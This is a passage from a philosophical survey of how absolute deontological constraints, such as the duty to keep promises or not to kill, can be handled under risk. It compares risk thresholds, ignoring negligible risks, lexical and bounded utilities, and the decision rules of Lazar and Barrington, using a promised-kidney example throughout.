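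Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch defend the risk threshold by applying it to each person separately. As Lee-Stronach explains, their reply applies to theories on which duties come from rights and only individuals have rights. B and D each face a 0.02 risk that the hospital will violate their right, which is below the 0.03 threshold. The 0.0396 risk that it will violate at least one of these rights doesn't count, because B and D have no joint right. The hospital may therefore make both transfers. Courts can stay open too, because a system nearly certain to punish some innocent people may still impose only a small risk on each person.

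Lee-Stronach points out that this works only if the duties are owed to particular people. If the hospital's duty is to avoid breaking its promise to anyone, whoever that is, the two risks add up again.

Even with duties to particular people, the problem returns when several acts put the same person at risk. Suppose the hospital passes B over for one kidney today and another next week, with an independent 0.02 probability each time that it had promised him that kidney. The probability that it breaks at least one promise to him is then 0.0396. Jackson and Smith make this objection with a patient who has three life-threatening conditions. Each treatment has a risk of harm below the threshold, but the three together exceed it. We could get either answer by counting the course of treatment as one act or as three. Lee-Stronach thinks this would be ad hoc without an independent reason for counting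 acts that way. Huemer grants that these cases are rarer than cases involving many people, so the proposal makes some progress.

Huemer has a more damaging objection. Joe is a soldier in a just war, and the most risk he may impose on any innocent person is 10%. He has three tactics, each of which would end the war and save many times more lives than it cost:

- He could shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% probability of being an innocent non-combatant.
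- He could bomb a building with 500 people in it. There is a 10% probability that they are all innocent and a 90% probability that they are all combatants.
- He could have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people.

The rule forbids shooting the brother, because that imposes a risk of more than 10% on one person. Destroying a city imposes a risk of exactly 10% on each inhabitant of the ten cities, so the rule allows it if the benefits are large enough. If Joe's only options were to shoot the brother or launch the missile, he would have to launch the missile. Weighing the consequences can't prevent this, because the threshold rules out the better tactic before the weighing starts.

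The example is extreme, but the same thing can happen with ordinary pollution. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, discusses a case from David McCarthy in which someone wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. Dumping it in a pond would expose one neighbour to a 1 in 1,000 risk of harm. Dumping it in a river would expose each of a million people to a 1 in a million risk. If those risks are independent, the probability that dumping it in the river harms someone is about 63%. A threshold for each person that falls between the two individual risks would forbid the pond and allow the river. Adding a limit on the risk to the whole group would bring back the agglomeration problem that the separate thresholds were meant to solve.

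### Ignoring very small risks

Another proposal is to keep the constraint absolute but leave negligible risks out of the calculation. Lee-Stronach suggested this for theories with lexical priority, and Martin Smith develops it. If a death outranks any number of headaches and every risk of death counts, you may not drive to the pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, because the drive carries perhaps a 1 in 10 million chance of a fatal accident. But if you may ignore any outcome with a probability below 1 in 5 million, you can ignore the accident and go.

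This cut-off is different from a risk threshold. On Huemer's description, an act whose risk is below t still needs good enough results to justify it. A risk below the cut-off counts for nothing at all. Smith calculates the value of an act a as

Σ Pr(o | a and no ignored outcome occurs) · u(o), summed over the possible outcomes o

With lexical utilities, one does this separately for each number in the vector. If every risk counts, giving the kidney to A is worth ⟨−0.02, 20⟩ and giving it to B is worth ⟨0, 5⟩, so B gets it. A cut-off of 0.03 removes the possible promise from the calculation, so giving the kidney to A is worth ⟨0, 20⟩ and A gets it.

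Lee-Stronach leaves ignored outcomes out of the model, while Smith keeps them in the model and excludes them through the decision rule, so that new evidence can make them count again. If the hospital found half of a letter to B, the probability of a promise might rise from 0.02 to 0.3. A model that had never included the promise could not take the letter into account.

Barrington objects that ignoring a risk also means ignoring how large it is. He imagines a doctor who has an absolute duty not to kill patients but may ignore risks below 1 in 500,000. One vaccine dose in 100 million is fatally defective. The doctor mixes in a chemical that turns a dose bright pink and makes it a hundred times more likely to kill. The pink dose's risk of 1 in a million is still below the cut-off, so the doctor has no reason to prefer the ordinary dose. Smith permits agents to ignore negligible risks but doesn't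 require them to, and this would still permit the doctor to use the pink dose.

Placing the cut-off between the two doses gives the right answer here. But suppose a third vaccine arrives that is ten times safer than the ordinary one. If the doctor lowers the cut-off again to favour the new vaccine, she can no longer ignore the risk from the ordinary dose, so she must rank that dose below giving no vaccine, which reverses her earlier ranking.

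Ignoring a possibility also affects other decisions. Barrington describes someone who has promised not to play the trumpet when his housemate is at home. The chance that the housemate is at home tonight is 1 in 365, and he ignores it. A rich friend then offers him a bet in which he wins a billion dollars if the housemate is at home and loses a penny if not. If he treats that possibility as impossible, he should turn the bet down. Similarly, a hospital that ignored the 0.02 probability of a promise would see no point in phoning B to ask.

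### One outcome or two

Barrington also argues that the verdicts depend on how we divide up the possible outcomes. Two military commanders, Boris and Doris, each want to test a missile, and both have an absolute duty not to kill civilians. Each missile has a 0.004 probability of malfunctioning, and each commander ignores any outcome with a probability below 0.003. If Boris's missile malfunctions, it will hit a building with 100 civilians inside. He can't ignore that outcome, so he may not fire. If Doris's missile malfunctions, it will hit either a building with 99 civilians or one with 101. Each of these outcomes has a probability of 0.002, so Doris ignores both and fires.

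It would be absurd to forbid one test and allow the other. Barrington points out that the two situations are different and that each description suits its own case, so we can't reply that one commander has described the situation badly. If there were enough buildings for a missile to hit, even a very probable killing could be split into outcomes whose probabilities all fall below the cut-off.

One response is to lower the cut-off when there are more possible outcomes. This fails in the case of Barrington's third commander, Morris. The probability that his missile will malfunction and kill civilians is just under 0.003, which is low enough to ignore, so he may test it. Suppose that after a safe test he will also win one of 400 equally likely prizes. Each prize has a probability of about 0.0025. To avoid ignoring every outcome, Morris has to lower the cut-off below 0.0025, but then he can't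 ignore the malfunction, so adding the prizes means he may no longer test the missile.

Lee-Stronach saw that a fixed cut-off could make an agent ignore every outcome, so he proposed treating an outcome as negligible if its probability is low relative to that of the act's most likely outcome. This always leaves at least one outcome to consider, but the verdicts still depend on how we divide the outcomes. Suppose a safe test has a probability of 0.998, a fatal one has 0.002, and the commander ignores any outcome less than 0.003 times as likely as the most likely one. The ratio is about 0.002, so he ignores the deaths. If we split the safe test into two equally likely outcomes, the ratio doubles to about 0.004 and he may no longer fire. The proposal doesn't help with Boris and Doris either, because the ratios are about 0.004 for Boris and 0.002 for each of Doris's two buildings.

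### Improbable and abnormal outcomes

Smith thinks the trouble comes from using probability to decide what to ignore. Dividing an outcome into parts also divides its probability, so we can always make the parts as improbable as we like. He proposes ignoring outcomes that are abnormal enough, where an outcome is more abnormal the more explanation it would need. A fatal crash on a short drive with a sober driver and a working car would need explaining, perhaps by sudden brake failure or someone running into the road. But if you hand someone a pill at random from a pile that contains a poisoned one, their getting the poison would need no special explanation.

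Formally, each proposition gets an abnormality rank, ab, which is 0 for the most normal propositions and higher for more abnormal ones. These ranks follow two rules:

ab(X or Y) = the smaller of ab(X) and ab(Y)

ab(o | a) = ab(o and a) − ab(a)

Under the first, "X or Y" needs only as much explanation as whichever of the two needs less. Under the second, the abnormality of an outcome given an act, ab(o | a), is how much explanation the outcome needs beyond what the act itself needs. Smith ignores an outcome when this abnormality is above some chosen rank, and then calculates expected utilities from the probabilities of the remaining outcomes.

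An agent can never ignore every outcome. If she does a, one of its outcomes must occur, so the statement that one of them occurs has rank 0 given a. By the first rule, at least one outcome then has rank 0 as well.

Dividing an outcome can't cause a risk to be ignored either, because at least one of the parts will be as normal as the whole. Smith admits that his verdicts can still change when we divide an outcome that could come about in both normal and abnormal ways. But he proves that there is always a division fine enough that dividing further doesn't change the verdicts.

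This deals with Barrington's missiles, provided it would be no more abnormal for Doris's missile to hit one building than the other. Boris and Doris then get the same verdict, which depends on why missiles malfunction. If one missile in 250 has a hidden fault and they choose theirs at random, a malfunction would need no special explanation, and neither may fire. If a malfunction would take an unusual series of failures, both may fire.

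In his 2024 paper, Smith gives a further reason to care about abnormality. Suppose someone loads one bullet into one of 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, picks a revolver at random and fires it at a sleeping man. The probability of killing him is 1 in 600,000. A rule that ignored risks below 1 in 500,000 would treat this like making toast, which has a tiny chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. Smith thinks we may use force to stop the shooter but not the person making toast. A fatal fire would need explaining, whereas a death from the revolver would not. He also suggests that an agent is less responsible for harm that comes about only through an independent factor, such as faulty wiring.

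For the promised kidney, it now matters where the 0.02 comes from. If the hospital normally records its promises carefully, an unrecorded promise to B would need an explanation, such as a lost form. The hospital may then be able to ignore that possibility and give the kidney to A. But if the hospital promised this kidney to one of fifty patients and then lost the name, it would be no surprise if that patient were B. The hospital then can't ignore the possibility, and with lexical priority A doesn't get the kidney. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several assumptions behind expected utility theory, including that what is permissible depends only on the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Smith's rule violates that assumption unless the reason for the risk is part of the outcome.

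Smith's approach also removes the agglomeration problem for negligible risks. If an unrecorded promise to B and an unrecorded promise to D are both too abnormal to matter, so is the possibility that the hospital made at least one of them. But the same reasoning applies to a hundred such transfers. If each has an independent 2% probability of breaking a promise, the probability that at least one does is about 87%, and the hospital may still ignore it. Smith finds it troubling that his account can classify a highly probable outcome as negligible. He suggests a stricter cut-off when the stakes are high and leaves a full answer for later work.

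The account can also be very demanding. Smith accepts that you may not give a friend a randomly chosen pill for a headache even if only one pill in a billion is poisoned. It seems to follow that a doctor with an absolute duty not to kill could not vaccinate anyone against a non-fatal disease if one dose in 100 million were known to be deadly.

Huemer's courts also remain a problem. If it would be normal for a large system to convict some innocent people each year, then by Smith's first rule at least one conviction must carry a risk that nobody may ignore. If nothing sets the cases apart, every conviction carries such a risk, and an absolute constraint forbids them all. If instead each wrongful conviction would need a special explanation, then so would the occurrence of any at all across a million trials. The courts could then ignore the possibility of punishing innocent people, even though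 they would almost certainly punish some.

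## Can the size of the disvalue make a constraint hold under risk?

Risk thresholds and cut-offs both apply to the probability of a violation. Someone could instead count every risk at its true probability and rely on the badness of a violation to keep the constraint in force. A violation could be infinitely bad, or bad in a way that outranks everything else. It could also be finitely bad, provided that the good weighed against it has an upper limit.

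### Infinitely bad violations

Smith imagines a patient with a disease that will be fatal without treatment. The doctor has three medications, and each would cure the disease but might trigger a fatal reaction. The probability of that reaction is 0.2 for one medication, 0.01 for another and 0.00000001 for the last. The doctor should obviously give the safest one. But if a death has infinite disutility, the expected disutilities are

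0.2 × ∞ = 0.01 × ∞ = 0.00000001 × ∞ = ∞

Infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, and no finite benefit changes the total. The medications therefore tie, and the doctor may give any of them, including the one that kills a fifth of patients.

Assigning infinite disutility to every violation also removes differences in how bad violations are. Barrington describes Gary, who has an absolute duty not to kill and must choose a car to drive to work. One is an ordinary safe car. Another is just as unlikely to crash, but its battery powers the safety system for the world's nuclear weapons, and a crash would launch them all. If every outcome in which Gary kills is infinitely bad, he has no reason to prefer the ordinary car.

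In the risky version of the kidney case, infinite disutility can be much too strict or much too lax. If it is certain that the hospital didn't promise the kidney to A, then B gets it, even if A would gain a thousand years of life. But if there is a one in a billion chance that the hospital promised it to A and forgot, both acts have an expected utility of −∞, and the hospital may do either. Since almost every act carries some tiny risk of breaking a promise, a constraint modelled this way would in practice forbid almost nothing.

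### Minimising the chance of a violation

A lexical vector does better with the medications. Its expected value is

EU(a) = ⟨−(expected number of violations), expected good⟩

The medications score −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001 in the first position, so the doctor gives the safest one. Gary avoids the nuclear car because a crash would kill billions of people, which makes the car's expected number of killings billions of times higher.

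The second number matters only when the first numbers are exactly equal, which almost never happens with real risks. An agent who maximises this vector will therefore minimise the expected number of violations, whatever else is lost. If searching old records would cost the hospital a million pounds and lower the chance of a single broken promise by one in a billion, the hospital must pay for the search unless the money could do more to prevent violations elsewhere, however many patients it would have treated. Gary may not drive even the safe car, since he is less likely to kill anyone by staying at home, where Barrington expects him to remain until he starves.

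Expected utility with ordinary numbers rules out the lexical vector because the vector violates continuity, one of the axioms behind expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the axiom this way: if an act is impermissible, it would still be impermissible if the probabilities were very slightly different. Under the lexical vector, giving the kidney to B is wrong if there is no chance that the hospital promised it to B, because A would gain more, but it becomes required if there is a one in a trillion chance of that promise.

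In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach accepts that the lexical rule gives even the slightest chance of doing right priority over a certainty of doing good, but proves that the rule meets his conditions for an adequate absolutist theory. One condition is that some acts should be permissible even though they might violate a constraint. The lexical rule meets it by permitting the least risky act available, which usually carries some risk. Barrington thinks that good results should also sometimes justify a small risk of a violation, even when a safer act is available. For example, I may drive a friend to the airport, although I would be less likely to kill a pedestrian if I stayed at home, and only Barrington's condition accounts for this.

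### A ceiling on other goods

An absolutist who accepts Barrington's condition seems to want two incompatible things. Enough good should justify a small risk of violating a constraint, but no amount of good should justify violating it for certain. If each extra life-year is worth the same, and some number of them justifies a 2% risk of breaking a promise, then fifty times that number justifies breaking it for certain.

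Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, offer a solution that uses only orthodox expected utility theory. They consider the view that you should save a life rather than prevent any number of mild headaches. Their solution resembles the penalty above a bound. The value of preventing each further headache shrinks so that the total stays below a ceiling, and saving a life is worth more than that ceiling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Black's *Absolute Prohibitions Under Risk* (2020) also takes this approach. In the encyclopedia's illustration, the value of saving lives never exceeds 100, while killing an innocent person has a disvalue of 1,000. No number of lives saved can justify a certain killing. But a 5% risk of killing has an expected disvalue of only 50, so saving enough people can justify it.

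We can apply this to the promised kidney with the same two numbers. Let n be the number of extra life-years that patients gain if the hospital gives the kidney to A instead of B, and let their value be

v(n) = 100(1 − e^(−n/50))

The value of n extra years of life, v(n), rises by about 2 points a year at first, then more slowly, and never reaches 100. Breaking a promise has a disvalue of 1,000. If the probability of breaking one is p, the hospital may give the kidney to A when v(n) is at least 1,000p. A would gain 15 more years than B, and v(15) is about 25.9, so the hospital may run a risk of up to about 2.6%. The actual risk is 2%, which has an expected disvalue of 20, so the transfer has a net expected value of about 5.9.

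Turning the formula round gives the number of extra life-years needed to justify each level of risk:

n = −50 ln(1 − 10p)

| Probability of breaking a promise | Extra life-years needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.3 |
| 2% | 11.2 |
| 5% | 34.7 |
| 9% | 115.1 |
| 9.9% | 230.3 |
| 10% or more | No number is enough |

The ceiling divided by the penalty works like a risk threshold, here 10%. Below that threshold, the good the hospital needs to justify a risk rises smoothly as the risk grows. Barrington grants that a model of this kind forbids large risks whatever the benefits, allows small ones for good enough reasons, and still responds to how likely and how serious a violation would be. A modeller can make a constraint more stringent by raising its penalty. With a penalty of 10,000, the hospital could never accept a risk above 1%. But someone still has to choose these numbers, and a 10% limit is no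 easier to defend than a particular risk threshold was.

The risks we want to allow limit how high the ceiling can be. If the benefit of one transfer justifies a 2% risk, that benefit is worth at least a fiftieth of the penalty. Since the penalty must be above the ceiling, the ceiling must be less than fifty times the value of that transfer, whatever curve we use. A programme of fifty such transfers therefore can't be worth fifty times as much as one, which is hard to believe when the benefits are years of people's lives.

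The proposal is much easier to believe about headaches. If curing one headache justifies a drive with a 1 in 10 million chance of a fatal accident, the same reasoning only puts the ceiling below ten million times the value of that cure. The proposal therefore seems most plausible when the lesser good is trivial and the risks are tiny, as in Lazar and Lee-Stronach's example.

### The second and third transfers

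Suppose two more kidneys arrive, and the hospital faces the same choice with each. Giving the kidney to the patient who would benefit more gains 15 life-years and carries an independent 0.02 probability of breaking a promise.

| Transfers | Extra life-years | Value of the life-years | Expected cost of broken promises | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 25.9 | 20 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 30 | 45.1 | 40 | 5.1 |
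| 3 | 45 | 59.3 | 60 | −0.7 |

The second transfer adds 19.2 to the value and 20 to the expected penalty, so the hospital should make only one. If its only options were two transfers or none, it should make two, but if they were three or none, it should make none. A finite penalty without a ceiling doesn't have this result.

The patients who would gain from the second and third transfers need their kidneys as much as A does, and the risk of breaking a promise is the same. The hospital turns them down only because it has already helped somebody else. Lee-Stronach asks of his own proposal why one person's benefit should be worth less because other people benefit too.

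Starting again at zero for each decision would bring back the agglomeration problem. Each transfer would have a net value of 5.9, so the hospital could make all three on three different days. But a manager who had to approve all three in one decision would have to refuse, because their combined net value would be −0.7.

If the hospital keeps a running total instead, it becomes more cautious with each success. Once its programme has produced 500 extra life-years, the next 15 add only about 0.0012 to the value. To gain those years, the hospital could accept only a probability below about 1 in 850,000 of breaking a promise, compared with 2.6% for the first patient. Counting all the good in the world, as a utility function over whole outcomes might be expected to do, would be worse still. The value would already be so close to its ceiling that no further benefit could justify any noticeable risk,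 and the hospital would act almost as if it followed the lexical rule.

### Choices near the ceiling

The ceiling also affects decisions in which no constraint is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas's objection that bounded utilities lead to extreme risk aversion near the top of the scale. Suppose the hospital can fund either a treatment that will certainly produce 250 life-years or one that has a 99% chance of producing 10,000 and a 1% chance of producing none. The hospital must choose the certain treatment, because it is worth 99.3 and the risky one is worth at most 99, even if success would produce ten million life-years.

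Near the bottom of the scale, the agent becomes too willing to take risks. If the badness of lost life-years levels off in the same way, the hospital should accept a 99% chance of losing 10,000 life-years to avoid a certain loss of 250.

In his 2018 thesis, Lee-Stronach warns against relying on intuitions about risk, because psychologists have found that people give too much weight to small probabilities and make other systematic mistakes. That might be a reason not to worry about some odd verdicts, but I doubt it helps here, where the theory requires much more caution than most people would.

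The encyclopedia's other objection, due to Petra Kosonen, is that bounded utilities can conflict with the ex ante Pareto principle, which is roughly that you should choose one act over another if it gives each person better prospects. Suppose a hundred patients will each gain 5 years from a standard drug. A new drug has a 95% chance of giving all of them 10 years and a 5% chance of doing nothing for any of them. Each patient's expected gain from the new drug is 9.5 years, and we can suppose that each would prefer it. But the standard drug produces 500 life-years for certain, which is worth almost exactly 100, while the new one is worth only 95. A hospital that maximizes expected bounded utility must therefore give everyone the standard drug, even though every patient would prefer the new one.

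A defender of the ceiling could reject the principle. Barrington mentions an argument by Kosonen against it, that a risk might be small enough for each person to ignore but too large for the group to ignore. But this argument is awkward for a defender of the ceiling to use, because the ceiling was supposed to make it unnecessary to ignore small risks.

Lee-Stronach's definition of the bounded view suggests a different reply. He says that the value of the good diminishes when it competes with what is right. Neither choice of treatment involves a possible violation, so perhaps the life-years should count in full. The hospital would then fund the treatment that will probably produce 10,000 of them, and give the patients the drug they want. But suppose that funding the risky treatment also carried a one in a billion chance of breaking a promise. The good would then compete with the right, so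 the ceiling would apply. The hospital would have to choose the certain 250, and patients would lose thousands of expected life-years because of a risk that hardly anyone would notice.

Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn (2024), in *Absolutism and its Limits*, grant that a ceiling looks more promising than treating lives as infinitely important, but argue that it leads to a range of problems. Barrington adapts one of his cases from their work, which was unpublished at the time. This case tests whether a theory with ceilings can rank not killing above saving lives, and saving lives above money.

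He gives a killing a value of −10 million. Saving one life is worth 1 million, saving any number of lives is worth at most 5 million, and a dollar is worth 1. Gary can now drive a car that removes enough carbon from the air to save a life on each trip. The trip costs a dollar more than in the safe car. Gary should clearly pay the dollar, and the theory implies that he should.

But suppose that Gary runs a charity and that his arrival at work will save 5 million lives, whichever car he takes. The first of those lives uses up 1 million of the 5 million points available, which leaves an average of less than about 0.8 points for each of the others. One more life is worth less than that, so Gary should keep his dollar and let the extra person die.

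This verdict comes from capping the value of lives and then adding the value of money. We could instead combine lives and money into one total, in which a life always counts for more than any amount of money, and cap that total. One more life would then always raise the total by more than a dollar would, so Gary would pay. But the extra life would still have a reduced value compared with a killing. If the carbon car were very slightly more likely than the safe car to kill a pedestrian, Gary might have to refuse to save the extra person, even though he would have accepted a much larger risk to save the same person on an ordinary day.

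### Good that counts only if the duty is met

So far the ceiling looks like a device for getting the right answers, but Lee-Stronach tries to give it a moral basis. Critics of absolutism usually assume what he calls moral separability, the view that each morally relevant feature of an act contributes the same value whatever the act's other features. He proves that no theory can combine this assumption with maximising expected moral value and an absolute constraint. If each benefit keeps its full value, enough benefits will equal or outweigh any wrong of finite disvalue.

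Lee-Stronach thinks that absolutists should reject the assumption and that many already have. Kant held that a good will is the condition of the value of everything else, including happiness. Lee-Stronach imagines that we could secure society's future happiness by having an innocent child tortured. On his view, that happiness has little or no moral value as something we have done, because we tortured a child to produce it, so we don't need to say that the child's suffering is infinitely bad. He says we get the lexical rule if wrongdoing cancels all of the good's value, and the ceiling if it cancels only part of it.

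This seems a good account of why an absolutist would refuse under certainty. If the hospital knows that it promised the kidney to B, it can't defend itself by pointing to A's extra years, because it had no right to produce them that way. The account also avoids the implausible claim that a broken promise is as bad as many deaths.

It is less clear that it explains the verdicts under risk. Suppose the extra life-years count in full if the hospital breaks no promise and count for nothing if it breaks one, and that a breach also costs k. Then giving the kidney to A is worth

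(1 − p) × n − p × k

Under certainty p is 1, so the life-years count for nothing and the act is forbidden however large n is. But when p is less than 1, a large enough n always makes the total positive. With k at 1,000, for example, a transfer with a 50% chance of breaking a promise is justified once it gains more than 1,000 life-years. So if only actual wrongdoing cancels the good, the constraint is absolute only when a violation is certain, and violations almost never are. Adding the ceiling of 100 brings back a limit on risk, at about 9.1% instead of 10%. But that limit comes from the ceiling, and we still have no explanation of why life-years should have a ceiling when the hospital keeps all its promises.

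Lee-Stronach could say that the good loses value because the act risks a wrong, whether or not the wrong occurs. His framework allows this because it evaluates an act by its whole prospect (all its possible outcomes and their probabilities). Many deontologists would find the idea natural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who recklessly endangers another person and, by luck, does no harm. A deontologist may think this act was never equivalent to one certain to be harmless.

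In the kidney case, A's extra years would then be worth less even if the hospital had never promised the kidney to anyone, just because it might have. Orthodox expected utility theory can't represent this, because it doesn't let the utility of an act in one situation depend on how probable other situations were. The ceiling was attractive because it let an absolutist keep that theory unchanged, but justifying it this way would mean giving the theory up.

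## Do deontological values call for a different decision rule?

A ceiling on the value of life-years changes the utilities but keeps the rule of maximising expected utility. Some deontologists think the rule has to change too. Lazar and Barrington each amend it, while Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, argues that deontologists shouldn't multiply values by probabilities at all.

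### Permissions that fit no utility function

In an example that Lazar takes from the philosopher Frances Kamm, you may play golf rather than save a drowning child at great risk to yourself. You may save the child rather than keep an appointment. But you may not play golf rather than keep the appointment. If "you may choose x rather than y" means that x scores at least as high as y, then

u(golf) ≥ u(rescue) ≥ u(appointment)

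and so golf scores at least as high as the appointment, which would make golf permissible after all. No set of numbers gives all three verdicts.

Lazar concludes that reasons have two kinds of strength. A reason can be strong enough to justify an act without being strong enough to require it. Saving ten strangers can justify diverting a trolley towards two people, but it can't require you to let your own son die. If the only way to save your son is to divert a trolley towards two people, the duty not to kill them can require you to let him die. If reasons had only one kind of strength, saving your son would outweigh saving the ten, and saving the ten would outweigh killing the two, so you would be allowed to kill the two to save him.

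His rule, which he calls COST, still uses expected utility to measure how good an act is. An act is permissible if and only if it meets one of these conditions:

- No alternative has a higher expected utility.
- Every alternative with a higher expected utility either (i) has an unreasonable extra expected cost to the agent or (ii) is better only because of expected benefits to the agent.

Suppose a walker sees a stranger drowning. She can stay on the bank, in which case he will die. She can throw a rope, which is safe and has a 30% chance of saving him. Or she can swim out, which has a 90% chance of saving him but might kill her. Let each life be worth 100, and suppose an expected loss to her is unreasonable when it is more than a tenth of the stranger's expected gain. Throwing the rope gives the stranger an expected gain of 30. Swimming adds another 60, so she has to accept an expected loss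 of up to 6, which is a 6% risk of death.

| Her risk of death if she swims | Expected utility of swimming | Throwing the rope | Swimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 88 | Wrong | Required |
| 10% | 80 | Permissible | Permissible, and better |
| 70% | 20 | Permissible, and better | Permissible |

Staying on the bank is always wrong, because throwing the rope is better and requires no sacrifice from her. At a 10% risk, clause (i) lets her throw the rope although swimming would be better. At 70%, the rope is better, but only because it is better for her, so clause (ii) lets her swim. Her duty also depends on how likely the rope is to work. If it had an 80% chance of working, swimming would gain the stranger only another 10, and she would be required to swim only if the risk were 1% or less.

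I chose the limit of one tenth only for the example. In *Deontological decision theory and lesser-evil options*, Lazar and Graham (2019) treat the question of which costs are reasonable as separate from, and as fundamental as, which acts are better. A model that includes COST therefore needs two functions. In *Self-Ownership and Agent-Centered Options*, Lazar (2020) suggests that the agent's own interests have this special role because they belong to her, so she has a say in whether they count for or against an act.

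COST does not change the promised kidney case. The hospital gives up nothing of its own, so neither part of the second condition applies, and the hospital must maximise expected utility as before. The constraint on breaking promises is still only a penalty in the utility function.

### Harming as the lesser evil

A runaway trolley will kill five people unless you pull a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Many deontologists think you may pull the lever, but Lazar and Graham suspect most of them would deny that you must. Under COST you must, since pulling it is better and requires no sacrifice from you.

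One could say that pulling the lever does harm you, because you would become a killer and might be traumatised. Lazar and Graham ask us to imagine that your memory will be wiped straight afterwards. They also point out that if the harm to you were what made pulling the lever optional, a large enough payment would make it compulsory. That seems wrong, and the explanation puts your interests at the centre of a case where six other people's lives are at stake.

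Another explanation is that the two acts are roughly equal in value, or "on a par", so that neither is required. This gives the right verdicts under certainty. But suppose there are two unmarked levers. The first kills one person and saves the five, while the second kills two people and saves the five, which we can assume is wrong. If doing nothing is on a par with pulling the first lever and better than pulling the second, then gambling on a lever is worse than doing nothing unless you are almost sure which is which, so you would have to let the five die. Lazar and Graham, however, think it is permissible to take some risk of killing a second person to save five.

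They then raise the number in danger to twenty. The good lever now saves all twenty by killing one person, while the bad lever kills two people and saves only five. Since you might save many more lives, you should be allowed to take a bigger risk. But if doing nothing is still on a par with the good lever, pulling a lever at random is even worse than before, because the gap between the two levers has grown.

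Lazar and Graham argue instead that a requirement to harm someone is harder to justify than a permission. Their reasons are that people do not exist simply to be used for the greater good, and that a morality that requires you to harm someone endorses that harm more fully than one that merely allows it. I find this plausible from the perspective of the person on the side track. The five people on the main track might reply that a mere permission leaves their lives to the whim of whoever is at the lever.

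To allow for these cases, they add a third clause to COST's second condition, under which you may also turn down a better act because it would impose unreasonable extra expected costs on other people. Doing nothing is then permissible whichever lever is which, and you may also pull a lever if the risk of killing two is small enough, though they don't know how small that is. They also doubt that theorists can go on adding a clause for every new kind of permission.

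Lazar and Graham mention a more general principle that Lazar plans to defend. Let D(y, x) be the strength of your duty to do y rather than x, and P(x, y) the strength of your permission to do x rather than y, both weighted by probability. Then

x is permissible if and only if there is no alternative y with D(y, x) > P(x, y)

If every P is zero, and D(y, x) is the amount by which the expected utility of y exceeds that of x, the principle is the ordinary rule of maximising expected utility. A positive P allows for permissions of any kind. But the principle is less informative than COST, because it doesn't specify where the permissions come from.

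Spector (2016), in *Decisional nonconsequentialism and the risk sensitivity of obligation*, also rejects probability thresholds and proposes "expectational obligation" instead. Lazar and Graham object that he still ranks acts on a single scale, which leaves no room for permissions to do less than the best.

### Harm already done

COST assesses one choice at a time and counts only what each act would add from now on. Suppose the hospital plans a chain of donations that will gain 250 life-years but require breaking two promises, each with a penalty of 100. The plan has a net value of 50, so the hospital begins. After breaking both promises, it learns that the chain will fail unless it breaks two more. Continuing is worth 250 − 200 = 50 and stopping is worth nothing, so under COST it should continue. But a plan to break four promises for 250 life-years would have been worth 250 − 400 = −150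 at the start, so the hospital would not have begun.

Including the past in the outcomes doesn't change the comparison, because the first two breaches subtract 200 whether the hospital goes on or stops. Decision theorists usually think this is right, since sunk costs (losses you can no longer recover) shouldn't affect what you do next. Lazar argues that moral sunk costs should sometimes affect what is permissible now. In this example, they could count against breaking two more promises, or in favour of it, since if the hospital stops, it will have broken the first two for nothing. He concludes that moral philosophy needs a theory of how to act well over a series of choices.

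### A floor for expected violations

Barrington's rule, Filtered Maximization, is meant for absolutists. He thinks that an absolutist theory of risk should meet five conditions:

- No amount of good can justify a large enough risk of violating a duty.
- Enough good can justify a small enough risk.
- Worse violations count for more.
- More probable violations count for more.
- Higher-ranking duties take precedence over lower-ranking ones.

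He thinks that assigning infinite disvalue, ignoring small risks, and putting a ceiling on other goods each fail at least one of these. Under his own two-stage rule, the agent gives each outcome a "duty value", which measures how seriously she violates her duties in it, and removes every act whose expected duty value is below a fixed floor. She then chooses the remaining act with the highest expected value, which counts possible violations again along with everything else.

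Barrington assigns killing one person a duty value of −10 million and sets the floor on expected duty value at −1,000, so nobody may take more than a 1 in 10,000 risk of killing one person. In his example, Gary, a commuter with a duty not to kill, may drive a car with a 1 in a million risk of killing someone, because its expected duty value is −10. He may not drive a car whose crash would launch the world's nuclear weapons, because multiplying that value by eight billion deaths puts it far below the floor. If a self-driving car is safer and costs no more, he should take it, since the risk of killing still counts at the second stage. Nothing limits the total value of the lives he saves, so he should pay a dollar to save one more even if he is already saving five million.

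For the promised kidney, we can measure duty value in expected violations and set the floor at −0.03. At the second stage, we subtract 100 life-years for each broken promise.

| Situation | Expected violations | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of a promise to B | −0.02 if A gets it | A (18 against 5) |
| Half a letter raises the chance to 30% | −0.3 if A gets it | B, however much A would gain |
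| Certain promise to B | −1 if A gets it | B, however much A would gain |
| Promised to both | −1 if A or B gets it, −2 if unused | No act passes |

This rule combines a risk threshold with a finite penalty, and it avoids the ceiling's worst results. The hospital may choose a 99% chance of gaining 10,000 life-years over a guaranteed 250, even if doing so carries a one in a billion chance of breaking a promise. But the constraint takes effect abruptly. The hospital may weigh A's extra years against the promise when the risk of breaking it is 2.9%, but must ignore them when the risk is 3.1%. Barrington leaves open what to do when no act falls within the risk threshold.

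He also counts every act that passes the filter as permissible, and the best of these as supererogatory. This allows people to do less than the best, but it may be too permissive. The walker could stay on the bank and let the stranger drown, unless a separate filter required saving lives. Even then, a fixed minimum for that duty would not depend on how much she would have to sacrifice in the rescue.

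When some duties outrank others, Barrington repeats the filter for each rank. In this "cumulative filtration", the first filter might count only killings, the second both killings and broken promises, and the last everything. Suppose one treatment is just within the acceptable risk of killing and the acceptable risk of breaking a promise, while another has no risk of killing but slightly too high a risk of breaking a promise. If each filter counted only one duty, they would remove the second treatment and keep the first, which is more likely to kill. If the second filter also counts killings, the first treatment does much worse on it.

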